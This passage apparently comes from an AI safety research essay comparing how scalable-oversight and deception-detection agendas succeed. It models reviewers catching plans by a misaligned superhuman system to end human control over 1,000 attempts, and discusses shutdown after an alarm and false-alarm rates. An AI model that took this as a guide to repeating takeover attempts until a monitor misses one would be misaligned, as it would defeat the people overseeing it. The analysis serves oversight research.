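| Asymptotic guarantees | Little | If the AI is misaligned | Before use | Needs realistic limits | No | Binary | Proofs that hold for realistic amounts of data (threshold) |

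Some of these labels depend on what result a funder wants. Debate research, for example, has a binary goal if the funder wants a proof, but a graded one if the funder wants fewer mistakes on reversible decisions. Representation engineering and deception detection both use a model's internal activity, but the table labels them differently because a small change in behaviour can help users directly, while an alarm helps only if acting on it is practical.

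### Can one agenda fit two conceptions?

Success in scalable oversight can be graded for today's models and threshold-like for superhuman ones, even if the researchers do the same work. Suppose a method reduces the share of bad outputs that reviewers miss. For a current coding assistant, a bad output is a bug that users can repair later. For a misaligned superhuman system, suppose a bad output is a plan that would end human control, and the system makes 1,000 independent attempts.

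| Share of bad outputs missed | Bugs that reach users, per 1,000 | Chance that reviewers stop all 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | almost 0 |
| 25% | 250 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

Nearly all the benefit for the coding assistant comes from reducing the share missed from 40 to 1 per cent, while nearly all the benefit for the superhuman system comes from reducing it further, from 1 to 0.01 per cent. The early work still matters for the superhuman system if later researchers build on it, but a funder should not expect the risk to fall until that happens.

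The last column assumes that people keep running the system after they catch it. If they shut it down for good the first time, it gets only one attempt, since its first plan either succeeds or exposes it. The chance of disaster then equals the share of plans that reviewers miss, and reducing that share from 40 to 25 per cent reduces the risk by the same amount. The graded conception would fit again, although the remaining risk would be far too high to accept.

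People can follow such a rule only if they trust the alarms. If 91 per cent of alarms are false, a company that shut down a model at every alarm would soon have no models left, so it would probably keep the system running while it investigated. Fewer false alarms would make immediate shutdown more practical, which would make each improvement in oversight more valuable.
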